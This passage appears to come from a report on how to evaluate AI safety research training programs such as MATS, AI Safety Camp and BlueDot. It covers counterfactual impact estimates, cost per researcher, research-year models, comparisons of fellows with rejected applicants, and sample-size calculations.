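Asking the judge which steps they checked matters because an expert can give a confident score without reading a proof closely. NeurIPS deals with this by having reviewers rate their confidence on the review form, where only the highest rating requires them to have checked the details carefully.

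The judges also say which piece in each matched pair they would rather have written, or would recommend to a colleague. If the two insiders prefer the fellow's piece in eight of the ten pairs and the two outsiders prefer it in five, the evaluator should report both numbers. Averaging them to 6.5 would hide the fact that the program impressed only people who already liked its approach. The evaluator should also report how often judges within each group agreed, since a preference that only one insider holds is weak evidence.

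Ratings of people need a different method, because experts can't rate a person anonymously. When the program ends, each mentor can write down the probability that their fellow will pass the final check in two years. The organisers can later compare these probabilities with the results, which they couldn't do with a word like "promising". If the probabilities average 60% and only three of the 10 fellows pass, the organisers should start to suspect that their mentors are too generous. The mentors must keep these forecasts away from anyone who awards grants, or a first impression could become self-fulfilling.

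After two years, the judges rate the same 20 pieces again without seeing their earlier scores. They can now consider whether anyone found an error or used the idea. The panel should include at least two new judges, because the NeurIPS chairs rarely changed their minds about their own committees' decisions. The evaluator will have the original ratings on file, whereas the anonymous researcher in Chan's post relied on memory.

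If each judge spends an hour and a half on each piece, the first round takes 120 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $12,000, or 4% of the program's budget. A second round with six judges would cost another $18,000. Finding the judges may be harder than finding the money. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. A program that can't get four judges for 30 hours each could have them read a random half of the pairs. It should still keep the second round, because that is how the organisers will learn whether they can trust the judges' first verdicts.

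## Estimating what would have happened without the program

Even if a panel of theorists judges a fellow's paper to be good, the fellow might have written it without the program. Evaluators have mostly tried to find out by asking the fellows. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 training and career programs and found that every program that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own reports, and that none had published a comparison group.

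### What participants say they would have done

In its 2024 alumni survey, which fewer than half of alumni answered, MATS asked how the program had contributed to their publications. Of the respondents, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said the quality was "much higher".

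MATS published only a combined figure of 78% for "possibly" and "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means a 70% chance. MATS could then be responsible for anywhere from about 16 of every 100 publications, if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", to about 55, if everyone chose "probably".

It is also unclear how many people the 78% covers. Only 68% of respondents, or about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the percentage presumably refers to some or all of them. Their most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. A respondent could truthfully say that a post wouldn't exist without MATS and still believe that they would have written an equally good or better one elsewhere.

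Respondents could choose several answers, so the four percentages add up to 110%. One person, who had organised two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, answered that "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", that MATS had sped it up by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. They may have had a different conference in mind for each answer, but an evaluator can't tell whether to record that MATS caused an event or brought one forward.

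MATS also asked whether the program had made any outcome worse, a question few programs ask. One respondent would otherwise have learned more programming, and would probably also have spent some time on agent foundations. MATS may therefore have slightly reduced the time that person spent on theory, even if it made them more useful to alignment overall. Another said the experience had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

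Thirty percent of the alumni said they would have attended MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most significant finding, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway. MATS may be good at selecting such people and get credit for work they would have done without it. I think the figure is more ambiguous. An unpaid place would still have come with a mentor, an office and other researchers to talk to, and someone who expected to gain a lot from these would also be willing to give up the stipend. So the answer shows that these alumni were motivated, but it doesn't show what they could have done without a mentor.

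A more useful question is what people would have been doing instead. MATS asked scholars this at the start of its winter 2023–24 program. If MATS hadn't existed, 24% said they would most likely have spent the winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done so with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So up to 37% would have done alignment research that winter anyway, though most of them without a mentor.

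The remaining scholars weren't necessarily new to the field. A student who would have spent the winter in classes might have joined an alignment team the following year even without the program. The question covers only one season, whereas program organizers usually want credit for changing scholars' careers.

According to Conjecture, all five Refine participants said in the leaving survey that the program had been more useful than what they would have done by default. This is slightly better evidence than their recommendations, because the participants were comparing Refine with an alternative. But those already deeply involved in alignment presumably had a good alternative, and their answers don't show whether Refine was slightly better or much better. Conjecture didn't publish what the alternatives were.

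People answering such questions have to guess what they would have done without the program. They may give it too much credit out of gratitude, or too little because they prefer to think they would have succeeded without help, and nobody knows which error is larger. According to an analysis of a later alumni survey by MATS, the alumni's answers are their subjective view and "not a controlled estimate".

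### Checking against what people planned beforehand

BlueDot Impact had a better baseline for its 2022 alignment course because applicants had described their career plans before taking it. It received 450 applications and made 342 offers. It judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey, and found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than before the course.

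BlueDot claims to have caused only part of the increase. Of the 105 people, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes "most" of them would not be in the field without the course, but it counts all 20 in its conclusion.

The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total if that applies to everyone who received an offer. Dividing that total by all 123 graduates in the field gives about £1,200 each. Dividing by the 20 gives £7,500, and if "most" means 11 people, the cost is nearly £13,700 each. The estimate therefore varies more than tenfold depending on which graduates are counted.

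Nobody can revise a written plan afterwards to flatter the program. But people change their plans for many reasons, and in this case ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up. Some people who had no career plan in January 2022 would surely have become interested in AI safety by 2024 without any course, since they had already chosen to apply to one on alignment. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, as writing that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

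BlueDot may also have undercounted the people it added to the field. An applicant who wrote that they wanted to work on AI safety might still have given up without the course, so the 85 may include people who would not otherwise have entered the field, as well as people who entered it sooner because of the course.

BlueDot also says that in 2022 it had no idea who attended each session or did the reading. Some of the 123 graduates it now counts may have attended very little of the course, and it is hard to see how the course could have changed their careers. The staff of a program with 10 fellows at least know who attended.

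### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. In 2024, the consultancy Arb Research published an assessment of how many researchers the Camp had added to the field and what each had cost. The Camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for it. Thomas-Walters found no other program among her 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

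Holton and Yagudin began their assessment with a survey of people from every camp. Of 249 people, 24 replied. Four said the Camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research (elsewhere the assessment mentions five), and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four is 16.7% of those who replied, but the rate would be 1.6% of all 249 if nobody who didn't reply had changed course because of the Camp.

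They put more weight on career records. They looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after attending, not counting the camp project itself or anything that followed from it. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

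From this, Holton estimated that between 5% and 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and gave a 70% probability that the true rate lies in that range. The cost per new researcher follows from

cost = *B* / (*N* × *r*),

where *B* is the yearly budget, *N* the number of participants and *r* the share who become researchers because of the Camp. The organisers had proposed a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000, and the assessment assumes 100 participants a year.

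| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The summary of the assessment gives the cost as "roughly $12–30K per researcher", which leaves out the lowest and highest results. That is a reasonable way to describe the middle of the range, but the $12,000 figure combines the small budget with the low rate, while the $30,000 figure combines the large budget with the high rate. Once the organisers know their budget, they should use only the row for that budget. A camp that spends $300,000 costs between $30,000 and $60,000 per researcher, so someone who read only the summary would underestimate its cost.

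At the 1.6% rate, which is a floor, the cost would be about $37,000 on the small budget and $187,000 on the large one.

Holton and Yagudin compared their result with Long-Term Future Fund grants that pay people to build their skills, which averaged $53,000 a year. They argued that even if every such grant created a researcher, the Camp would cost about the same or less per researcher. The comparison isn't quite fair to the grants, because they cover a person's living costs, whereas a camp that spends $600 to $3,000 per participant leaves most of those costs to the participants.

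### How far to trust the estimate

The 7.9% rate is based on eight people. If the three camps were a random sample of similar camps, chance alone would make any rate from about 4% to 15% plausible. Holton's range is narrower, and he allowed a 30% chance that the true value lies outside it.

A larger uncertainty is whether these eight are the right people to count, because a first publication shows that someone has started doing research, but not that the Camp was the reason. A student about to begin a doctorate would probably have published within a few years anyway. The assessment acknowledges this problem, since the Camp attracts people already interested in AI safety.

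Removing people with research experience from the count doesn't solve the problem of estimating what would have happened without the program. A machine-learning researcher who had never thought about safety might attend the Camp and then switch fields. The Camp would have changed that person's career, but the filter would exclude them because of their earlier experience. A beginner who had been determined to work on alignment for years would still be counted. The filter sorts people by experience, but the evaluator needs to know what they already intended to do. BlueDot's application forms are better for this, and combining the two methods would improve both estimates.

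Publication is a particularly poor measure for theorists. Of the 101 people in the assessment, 67 had written something related to AI, including LessWrong posts, but only 48 had a publication by its definition. A fellow who explains a hard problem in forum posts would therefore probably not count as a new researcher, and Dovetail's first cohort, which wrote eight posts and no papers, might have counted as producing none.

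The three camps were also older and smaller than the ones the estimate is meant to cover. The fourth camp had 32 participants, excluding research leads, and the ninth had 130. To fill a camp of 100 or more, the organisers may have to accept less committed applicants, which would lower the rate, or they may reach people who would otherwise never have heard of the field, which would raise it. Holton said he trusted the data on these three camps more because they were all online and used a more consistent format, while the earliest camps met in person and probably attracted people who were already more interested in AI safety. He also thought it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on the much larger eighth camp.

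One former participant replied that encouragement to think of themselves as a researcher had helped them most, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person. If so, results from online camps are weak evidence about a program like AFFINE, where people lived together for a month.

Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research because they considered it too difficult. They used publications as a simpler but flawed measure. A funder therefore can't tell from the assessment whether $30,000 helped train someone who will lead a research team or someone who wrote one workshop paper.

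The assessment presents Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student in AI, as typical of the survey respondents who called the Camp pivotal, and Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, as the one with the most impact. Of the eight people from the career records, it names Fabien Roger at Redwood Research and Alex Mallen at EleutherAI. These organisations are known mainly for experimental work. Bushnaq comes closest to the programs in this report because he later mentored at AFFINE's seminar.

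So a theory program shouldn't use the $12,000 to $30,000 range as a benchmark. Nobody has measured what share of the Camp's new researchers did theory, but if it was one in five, each additional theorist would have cost $60,000 to $150,000.

Another difficulty is that Leech, whom the survey counts as a success, is a co-founder and director of Arb, the company that assessed the Camp. His fellow director Yagudin had also attended the Camp. Arb disclosed these ties in the assessment. Leech left the main work to Holton, who had no connection with the Camp, though the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. One of the organisers later agreed that the ties and the commission were good reasons to look for unsound premises. The estimate of 5–10% depends mainly on the career records, so leaving Leech out of the survey would hardly change it. But narrowing the 21 people to eight required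 judgement, and a second person with no stake in the result should have repeated that step.

Holton's expectations count slightly in the Camp's favour. He had expected to find that virtually everyone was already heading into AI safety before the Camp, and he was surprised by how many people credited it.

A representative of MATS objected that the assessment ignored some benefits, such as people learning to lead research projects, which the field badly needs. One of the Camp's organisers agreed and said that several research leads had told them the same thing. Holton accepted the point and explained that he and Yagudin had treated any effect they couldn't measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative. Leaving out benefits does make an estimate more conservative, but they also assumed that the Camp did no harm to its participants or the field, and leaving out harm makes an estimate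 more generous.

### Counting research years instead of researchers

When evaluators calculate cost per researcher, someone who stays in the field for two years counts as much as someone who stays for twenty, so some evaluators prefer to count quality-adjusted research years. The unit comes from models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies it to four student programs.

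One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at their most productive. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop small changes to an input from fooling a model. Other kinds of work count for more or less. An hour from an engineer or a doctoral student is worth 0.1 of a scientist's hour, and an hour from a professor is worth 10. The expected total for one participant is

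*e* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*,

where *e* is the weight for the kind of job, including the chance of getting it, and *a* is ability. The integral runs over 60 years and multiplies the hours worked (*h*) by the relevance of the topic (*v*), productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance of still being in AI (*s*). The evaluator calculates this once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the program's effect.

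In a simplified example from the analysis, ten undergraduates take part in a program that costs $200,000, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Because of the program, they would work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. With every other weight set to one, each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years, so the program adds 11.6 years, or 58 per million dollars.

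When a reader of the Camp's assessment pointed to these models, Holton converted the $30,000 cost of a new researcher into research years per million dollars. He assumed that a new researcher does ten years of quality-adjusted work, already discounted for time, and got 333, which seemed to him similar to the Center's estimate for its own summer course for undergraduates. But the Center's final figure for that course is 19. Its figures were 190 and 270 at earlier stages, before the model accounted for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount.

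Another reader explained why ten discounted years is impossible. The Center treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, so even an endless career adds up to only 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 years. Ten consecutive years come to about 4.5. Holton corrected his figure accordingly and halved it again, because he guessed that half of the Camp's new researchers would be scientists and ignored the engineers:

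333 × 0.45 / 2 ≈ 75 research years per million dollars.

He added that a three-year delay before people start work would roughly halve the estimate again, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. The estimate fell from 333 to about 38 in one exchange of comments, without any new information about the Camp. It still depends on the assumptions that every researcher stays for ten years, which nobody has observed, and is as able as the average machine-learning researcher.

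For a theory program, the relevance weight matters more than all of these. The Center's staff believe that research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, is ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and they give some other topics a weight of zero. A sceptic about agent foundations would also give it zero, which would make a theory program worth nothing whatever it cost, while a supporter might give it ten. Because experts disagree about whole research directions, the evaluator should show the result for several weights instead of choosing one.

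The discount also affects theory more than most research, because theorists take longer to become productive. The analysis bases the 20% on the argument that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early work influences everyone who comes later. That could favour people who enter a neglected theoretical field now. It also notes that others might prefer later research, when better concepts and more advanced models will be available. It describes most of its inputs as quick first guesses, so I would use research years to compare versions of one program under the same assumptions, and would not treat the totals as measurements.

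### Adding a researcher, bringing one in sooner and filling a job

A program adds more research time by recruiting someone who would never have worked on alignment than by helping someone start sooner. Suppose a fellow works on alignment for the next ten years because of a program and would otherwise never have done so. At a 20% annual discount, the program has added about 4.5 research years. If the fellow would have started a year later anyway and stopped at the same date, it has added one year at most. If the delay would have been only six months, it has added half a year, so it would take nine such fellows to equal one who would never have entered the field.

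MATS says that much of its value comes from acceleration. In reply to the Camp's assessment, a MATS representative argued that many scholars would have entered AI safety eventually but would have taken much longer to become competent without a mentor. The Camp's organisers answered that this comparison suited MATS but not the Camp, whose participants include people with jobs who want to try some safety research on the side. Both can be right, but each program should report the effect it claims, either how many months sooner participants became competent or how many would otherwise be working elsewhere.

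If all 20 of BlueDot's additions are real and each will work for ten years, they are worth about 89 research years by this reckoning. If the course also brought the other 85 people in six months sooner, that adds about 42. Bringing people in sooner is then nearly half as valuable as the additions, but it involves four times as many people and the evidence for it is much vaguer.

Several programs can also claim the same person as a success. One reader of the Camp's assessment had left a job, joined the Camp while taking BlueDot's course, attended two rounds of MATS and then lived on research grants. Similarly, Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without it, while the Camp's assessment lists Apollo among the projects its alumni later worked on together. Both claims may be true if both programs were necessary. But a funder who adds up every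 program's successes will count some people more than once, and the full cost of the reader's career change includes what each program spent on that person.

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found anyone as good. Programs have asked their fellows about the first condition, but none of the 17 programs had published anything on the second, which requires asking employers. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied.

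What would have happened without the program depends on what the field lacks. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programs in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If that is right, a junior research post will attract plenty of good applicants, and placing a fellow in it mainly changes who gets the job. The program may still have helped the employer by identifying a strong candidate, and the rejected applicant may do something else useful.

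Theorists more often live on grants than on salaries, so they usually displace other grant applicants. As one reader of the Camp's assessment explained, if a fund can support 20 projects and a new theorist proposes the best one, the fund drops the project that would have come twentieth. The theorist's contribution is the difference in value between their work and that project, which could be large for an excellent theorist and close to nothing for one who only just got funded.

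This gives programs like PIBBSS an advantage that a count of placements would not show. When an assistant professor of mathematics spends a third of their time on alignment, a university is already paying the salary, and no alignment researcher loses a post or a grant. Holton and Yagudin likewise point out that when researchers find support from governments or industry, their later work costs the original funder nothing. A Dovetail fellow who needs a grant every year costs more to support, even if the training cost the same. Holton and Yagudin roughly calculate from the Long-Term Future Fund's records that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year.

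### What the example program bought

At 18 months, six of the example program's 10 fellows work in AI safety, so the program spent $50,000 for each person placed. If four of the six would be in the field even without the program, it added only two people and spent $150,000 for each.

To estimate what would have happened without the program, the organisers should ask on the application form what the applicant will do if rejected, before gratitude to the program can bias the answer. They should ask for specifics, such as other applications, savings and job offers, and then for a probability: "If we don't offer you a place, how likely are you to be working at least half-time on AI safety in 18 months?" They should also ask the same question about theoretical alignment research.

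Suppose the six fellows had answered 90%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 20% to the first question. Four of them, on average, would have been in the field anyway, so the program added two. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If each fellow underestimated their chances by 10 percentage points, the program added 1.4 people, at $214,000 each. If each overestimated them by 10 points, it added 2.6, at $115,000 each.

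The organisers also have to include the four fellows whom they haven't placed. Some of them might have entered the field if the program hadn't discouraged them or taken up six months of their time. If each had put their chance of entering without the program at 25%, we would expect one of the four to have done so. The program's net effect is then one person instead of two, at a cost of $300,000. Both BlueDot and Arb counted only gains in the size of the field. A fellow may benefit from discovering early that they dislike research, but this doesn't make the field larger.

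Two of the six placed fellows are theorists, the kind of researcher the program exists to produce. The number of theorists the program added depends on which two they are, though it would report the same numbers of placements and theorists either way. If they are the two who gave themselves a 50% and a 20% chance, and their chances of doing theory without the program were no higher, it added at least 1.3 theorists, at no more than about $231,000 each. If they are the two who said 90%, and their chances of doing theory were just as high, it added 0.2, at $1.5 million each.

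If the other four placed fellows would all have arrived a year later without the program, the organisers should report that separately. Two additions of 4.5 research years each and four accelerations of one year each come to about 13 research years, or 43 per million dollars, before any adjustment for ability or relevance. Without the accelerations, the figure is 30 per million dollars.

The fellows' probabilities are forecasts, and the organisers can estimate how accurate they are by looking at the rejected applicants, who answered the same question and then did not get a place. If only half of the rejected applicants who gave themselves an 80% chance of being in the field without the program ended up in it, the fellows were probably too confident as well, and the program added more people than their answers suggest.

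## Comparing fellows with rejected applicants, and the limits of small cohorts

The later careers of applicants who just missed a place are a rough guide to what the fellows would have done without the program, because these applicants also wanted to attend and scored about as well as the last people admitted. A small program can make this comparison in a few days, but with 10 people in each group, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

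### What 17 programs have published

None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit had published a comparison of fellows with rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI tools to search the programs' public documents, then checked every figure against the live page. Her audit covers PIBBSS, AI Safety Camp, MATS and BlueDot, among others, but not Refine, Dovetail or AFFINE. The table also applies her five questions to those three, using their own published accounts.

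| Question | Yes, out of 17 | Refine | Dovetail | AFFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it publish a comparison group or follow up rejected applicants? | 0 | No | No | No |
| Did it give a response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims? | 2 | Yes, five out of five | No such survey | No |
| Did it publish a full cost per outcome? | 1 | No | No, only its spending | No, only a budget |
| Did it fix its outcome measures before a cohort ran? | 0 | Partly | No | Only in general terms |
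| Did it publish caveats about its methods beside the main result? | 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Refine does fairly well here, although it had only five participants and closed after one cohort. Stating an aim beforehand and reporting how many people answered a survey cost almost nothing, so even programs with small budgets should do both.

Thomas-Walters also found that the most impressive figures tended to appear in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs, which runs a research program, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but this figure appears only in recruitment posts. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates.

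The audit counts only what programs have published. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. He added that AI Safety Camp probably commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to do so. Both points are fair, but neither helps an applicant or smaller donor who must rely on public evidence.

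The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says that the assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and that it chose the outcome measures before sending out the survey, though not before running the bootcamps. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

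### How to compare fellows with near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters's proposed design uses information that most programs already have. For the example program, it would work like this:

1. The organisers keep every applicant's score as it stood on the day of the decision.
2. They take the 10 fellows and the 10 rejected applicants with the highest scores. A larger program would use only the fellows nearest the cutoff.
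3. Before anyone looks up a career, they publish the outcome they will measure and the date. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. A theory program would add a separate count of people doing theoretical alignment research.
4. Someone who doesn't know who was admitted puts each career into a category.
5. The organisers compare the two groups and publish the result, whatever it is.

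The follow-up date has to be counted from the admission decision because rejected applicants have no program end date. If the example program starts immediately, a check 18 months after the decision comes only a year after the fellows leave, while the near-miss applicants have had all 18 months to look for work. The organisers could check at 24 months instead, which would match the follow-up at 18 months after the program's end.

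Fellows tend to list the fellowship on their public profiles, which makes it harder to hide who was admitted. A second person should copy out everyone's current work and recent papers, leaving out any mention of the program. That person should spend the same amount of time searching for each fellow and rejected applicant, because otherwise the organisers will find their own alumni more easily and mistake that for a difference in careers.

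The organisers also need a legal and ethical basis for using the scores, because people supplied the information to apply for a place, not to be part of a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says a program needs either fresh consent from past applicants or a legitimate-interests assessment, a written justification for using personal data without asking again. For future rounds, she recommends a consent checkbox on the application form. The analysts should work with codes instead of names and report nothing about individuals. With only 10 people in a group, even a table of job categories could identify someone, so the example program should publish only totals.

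Some near-miss applicants will attend the program later or go to another one. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. Rejected applicants who later get into MATS or another program should stay in the comparison group, because getting into another program is part of what happens to people whom this program turns away. If three of the 10 near-miss applicants go to MATS and do well there, the fellows might have done the same if they had been rejected.

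### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Fellows and near-miss applicants still differ a little, because the fellows scored higher. To allow for this, an evaluator can use regression discontinuity, which means plotting each applicant's outcome against their score and drawing one line through the people below the cutoff and another through those above it. Both lines slope upwards because better applicants will usually do better with or without the program. If the program has an effect, there is also a gap between the lines at the cutoff.

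Suppose the admission cutoff is a score of 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in the field rises steadily from 20% at a score of 60 to 30% just below 70. Among fellows, it rises steadily from 50% at 70 to 60% at 80. If the scores are evenly spread, the averages are 25% and 55%, a difference of 30 percentage points. But the jump at the cutoff is 20 percentage points, and the other 10 come from comparing stronger applicants with weaker ones.

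The method depends on nothing else changing at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 and an organiser raises the score of a candidate they like from 69 to 71, the people just above the cutoff are no longer comparable with those just below it. The scores should therefore be final before anyone knows the cutoff.

Data from MATS suggest that the order of applicants near a cutoff is fairly arbitrary. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The unsigned analysis concludes that fine ranking among the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The three cohorts had only 55 to 67 usable records each, and mentors rated only the people who got in, so the result doesn't show that applications fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones. MATS (2026) reports that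 the combined application score was good at identifying people whom no mentor would want.

Dovetail's first round shows how the design can fail in a very small program. Altair accepted three of the four applicants he interviewed, so the obvious comparison group, the interviewees he rejected, is one person. He also turned some applicants down because they were too advanced for him to help, and others because their interests were too far from his. The applicants who were too advanced didn't narrowly miss the cut, and including them in the comparison group would make the program look worse than it was.

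### What happened to scientists who just missed a grant

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Of those just above the cutoff, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. No other neighbouring ranks showed a similar gap, which suggests that winning the first grant caused it.

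It isn't obvious that the grant made anyone a better scientist, since publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff. Winners were more likely to apply for the later grant (59% against 40%), which explains part of the gap in success. About a quarter of the near misses who applied won it, or 10% of all near misses. If near misses had applied as often as winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won, which would close nearly a third of the gap.

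Comparing fellows with rejected applicants measures the effect of being accepted instead of rejected. If rejection discourages people from continuing in alignment, the fellows will look better even if the program taught them nothing. Organisers can check for this by asking near-miss applicants what else they applied for afterwards. They should also expect some of the benefit to come from the program's name. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skill and 30 with strengthening their résumé, which may only change who gets a job.

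The Dutch result may also be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 14 grant programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of the funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18% of the unfunded. Most of these programs had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one. They couldn't rule out that the small difference was due to chance, even with 1,699 people near the cutoff, and the four theory programs have far fewer people.

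### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that six of the example program's 10 fellows work in the field at the follow-up, and four of the 10 near-miss applicants do. The difference is 20 percentage points, or two extra people. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one cohort to the next, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.22.

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −23 to +63 percentage points, so the program might have tripled its fellows' chances or reduced them considerably. This interval is too narrow if fellows influence one another, for example if several join a project that one of them started.

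A larger study could settle the matter. If *p* and *q* are the true rates for the two groups and *m* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)².

This gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect the difference four times out of five.

| True rate for fellows | True rate for near-miss applicants | People needed in each group |
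|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 55% | 45% | about 390 |

With 10 people in each group, the example program could reliably detect only an effect that quadrupled its fellows' chances. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the usual test would detect the difference only about 13% of the time. To detect it reliably, the program would need 97 fellows, which would take 10 cohorts and cost $3 million. The third row is more relevant to a theory program, because few people in either group will end up doing theory. A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, because the evaluator has to estimate the slopes as well as the jump.

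PIBBSS is in a better position because its rounds from 2022 to 2024 had 50 fellows, all of whom finished long enough ago for their outcomes to be checked. If PIBBSS could trace 50 near-miss applicants and found a rate of 60% for fellows and 40% for applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about +1 to +39 percentage points. That would be weak evidence by the standards of medicine, but much better than anything a theory program has published.

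A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism warned about the opposite mistake. A study that is too small will usually find no clear effect, and people may then conclude that the program doesn't work. An interval from −23 to +63 doesn't support that conclusion either. Before starting the study, the organisers should calculate the interval they expect and decide whether any plausible result would change their plans.

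### When most of the value comes from a few people

Rare successes are even harder to measure. If each of Refine's five participants had a 5% chance of founding a new research agenda, there would be a 77% chance that none of them did (0.95⁵). Even if each participant's chance were four times as high, at 20%, there would still be a 33% chance of no successes (0.8⁵). At the usual 95% confidence level, no successes among five participants would rule out only success rates above about 45%. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 59 participants with no successes.

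One commenter, drawing on work with ML4Good, objected that comparing people near the cutoff can miss most of a program's impact. A bootcamp might admit 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The 15th and 16th candidates are much alike, but nobody comparable to the top three gets rejected. The commenter didn't think anyone rated in the bottom tenth of those admitted had ever turned out to be among the best.

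The commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism similarly worried that the comparison might understate a program's impact if one person in a cohort of 60 contributed about half of it. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety anyway, so the program may change more for people near the cutoff. She accepted that the comparison gives only the effect on people near the cutoff. It can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but it doesn't settle whether the program should exist.

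Her reply works better for whether people enter the field than for what they achieve there. Suppose one fellow's future research is worth 20 times that of an ordinary researcher. If the program makes that research 10% better, for example by steering the fellow to a more important question, it adds as much value as two ordinary researchers. The fellow would have had the same kind of job either way, so a comparison of careers would show no effect. Refine was trying to produce such researchers, and arguably every program for theorists is too.

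The objection assumes, however, that organisers can recognise the best people in advance. That may be easier for a bootcamp than for a theory program. The senior researcher in Chan's post did not initially pick out the two people they later rated highest, one of whom had at first seemed below average. If the strongest future researchers are spread throughout the ranking, some will be just below the cutoff, and a large enough study would find them. A program that keeps its application scores can check how its most successful alumni ranked when they applied.

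### Objections about mentors, speed and delay

Kidd's main answer to the audit was that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to change whether they get hired, although he said it had done that for many alumni. Thomas-Walters thought this might make a comparison easier, because anyone can observe how long a person takes to find their first role. If those times vary with a standard deviation of 12 months, about 63 people per group would be enough to detect a program that saves six months, and about 16 for one that saves a year. Some people never find a role, so the evaluator would need a method that accounts for those still without one when the study ends. A theory program would also have to count a year's grant as a role.

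Mentors are a more practical obstacle, because MATS can't make them accept anyone. Kidd described them as MATS's main client, since they volunteer their time and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. In the summer 2026 round, each research stream ranked its own applicants, so there was no single cutoff for the whole program. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

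An evaluator can study past selection decisions without asking mentors to choose differently. Within each stream's ranking, the evaluator can compare the last person accepted with the first person rejected. This comparison can't account for what a mentor noticed but didn't write down. One commenter, who had run a failed hiring round in industry, found afterwards that panel members had used the same labels for different qualities. If two people scored the same applications, the organisers should check how much their scores differed before relying on them.

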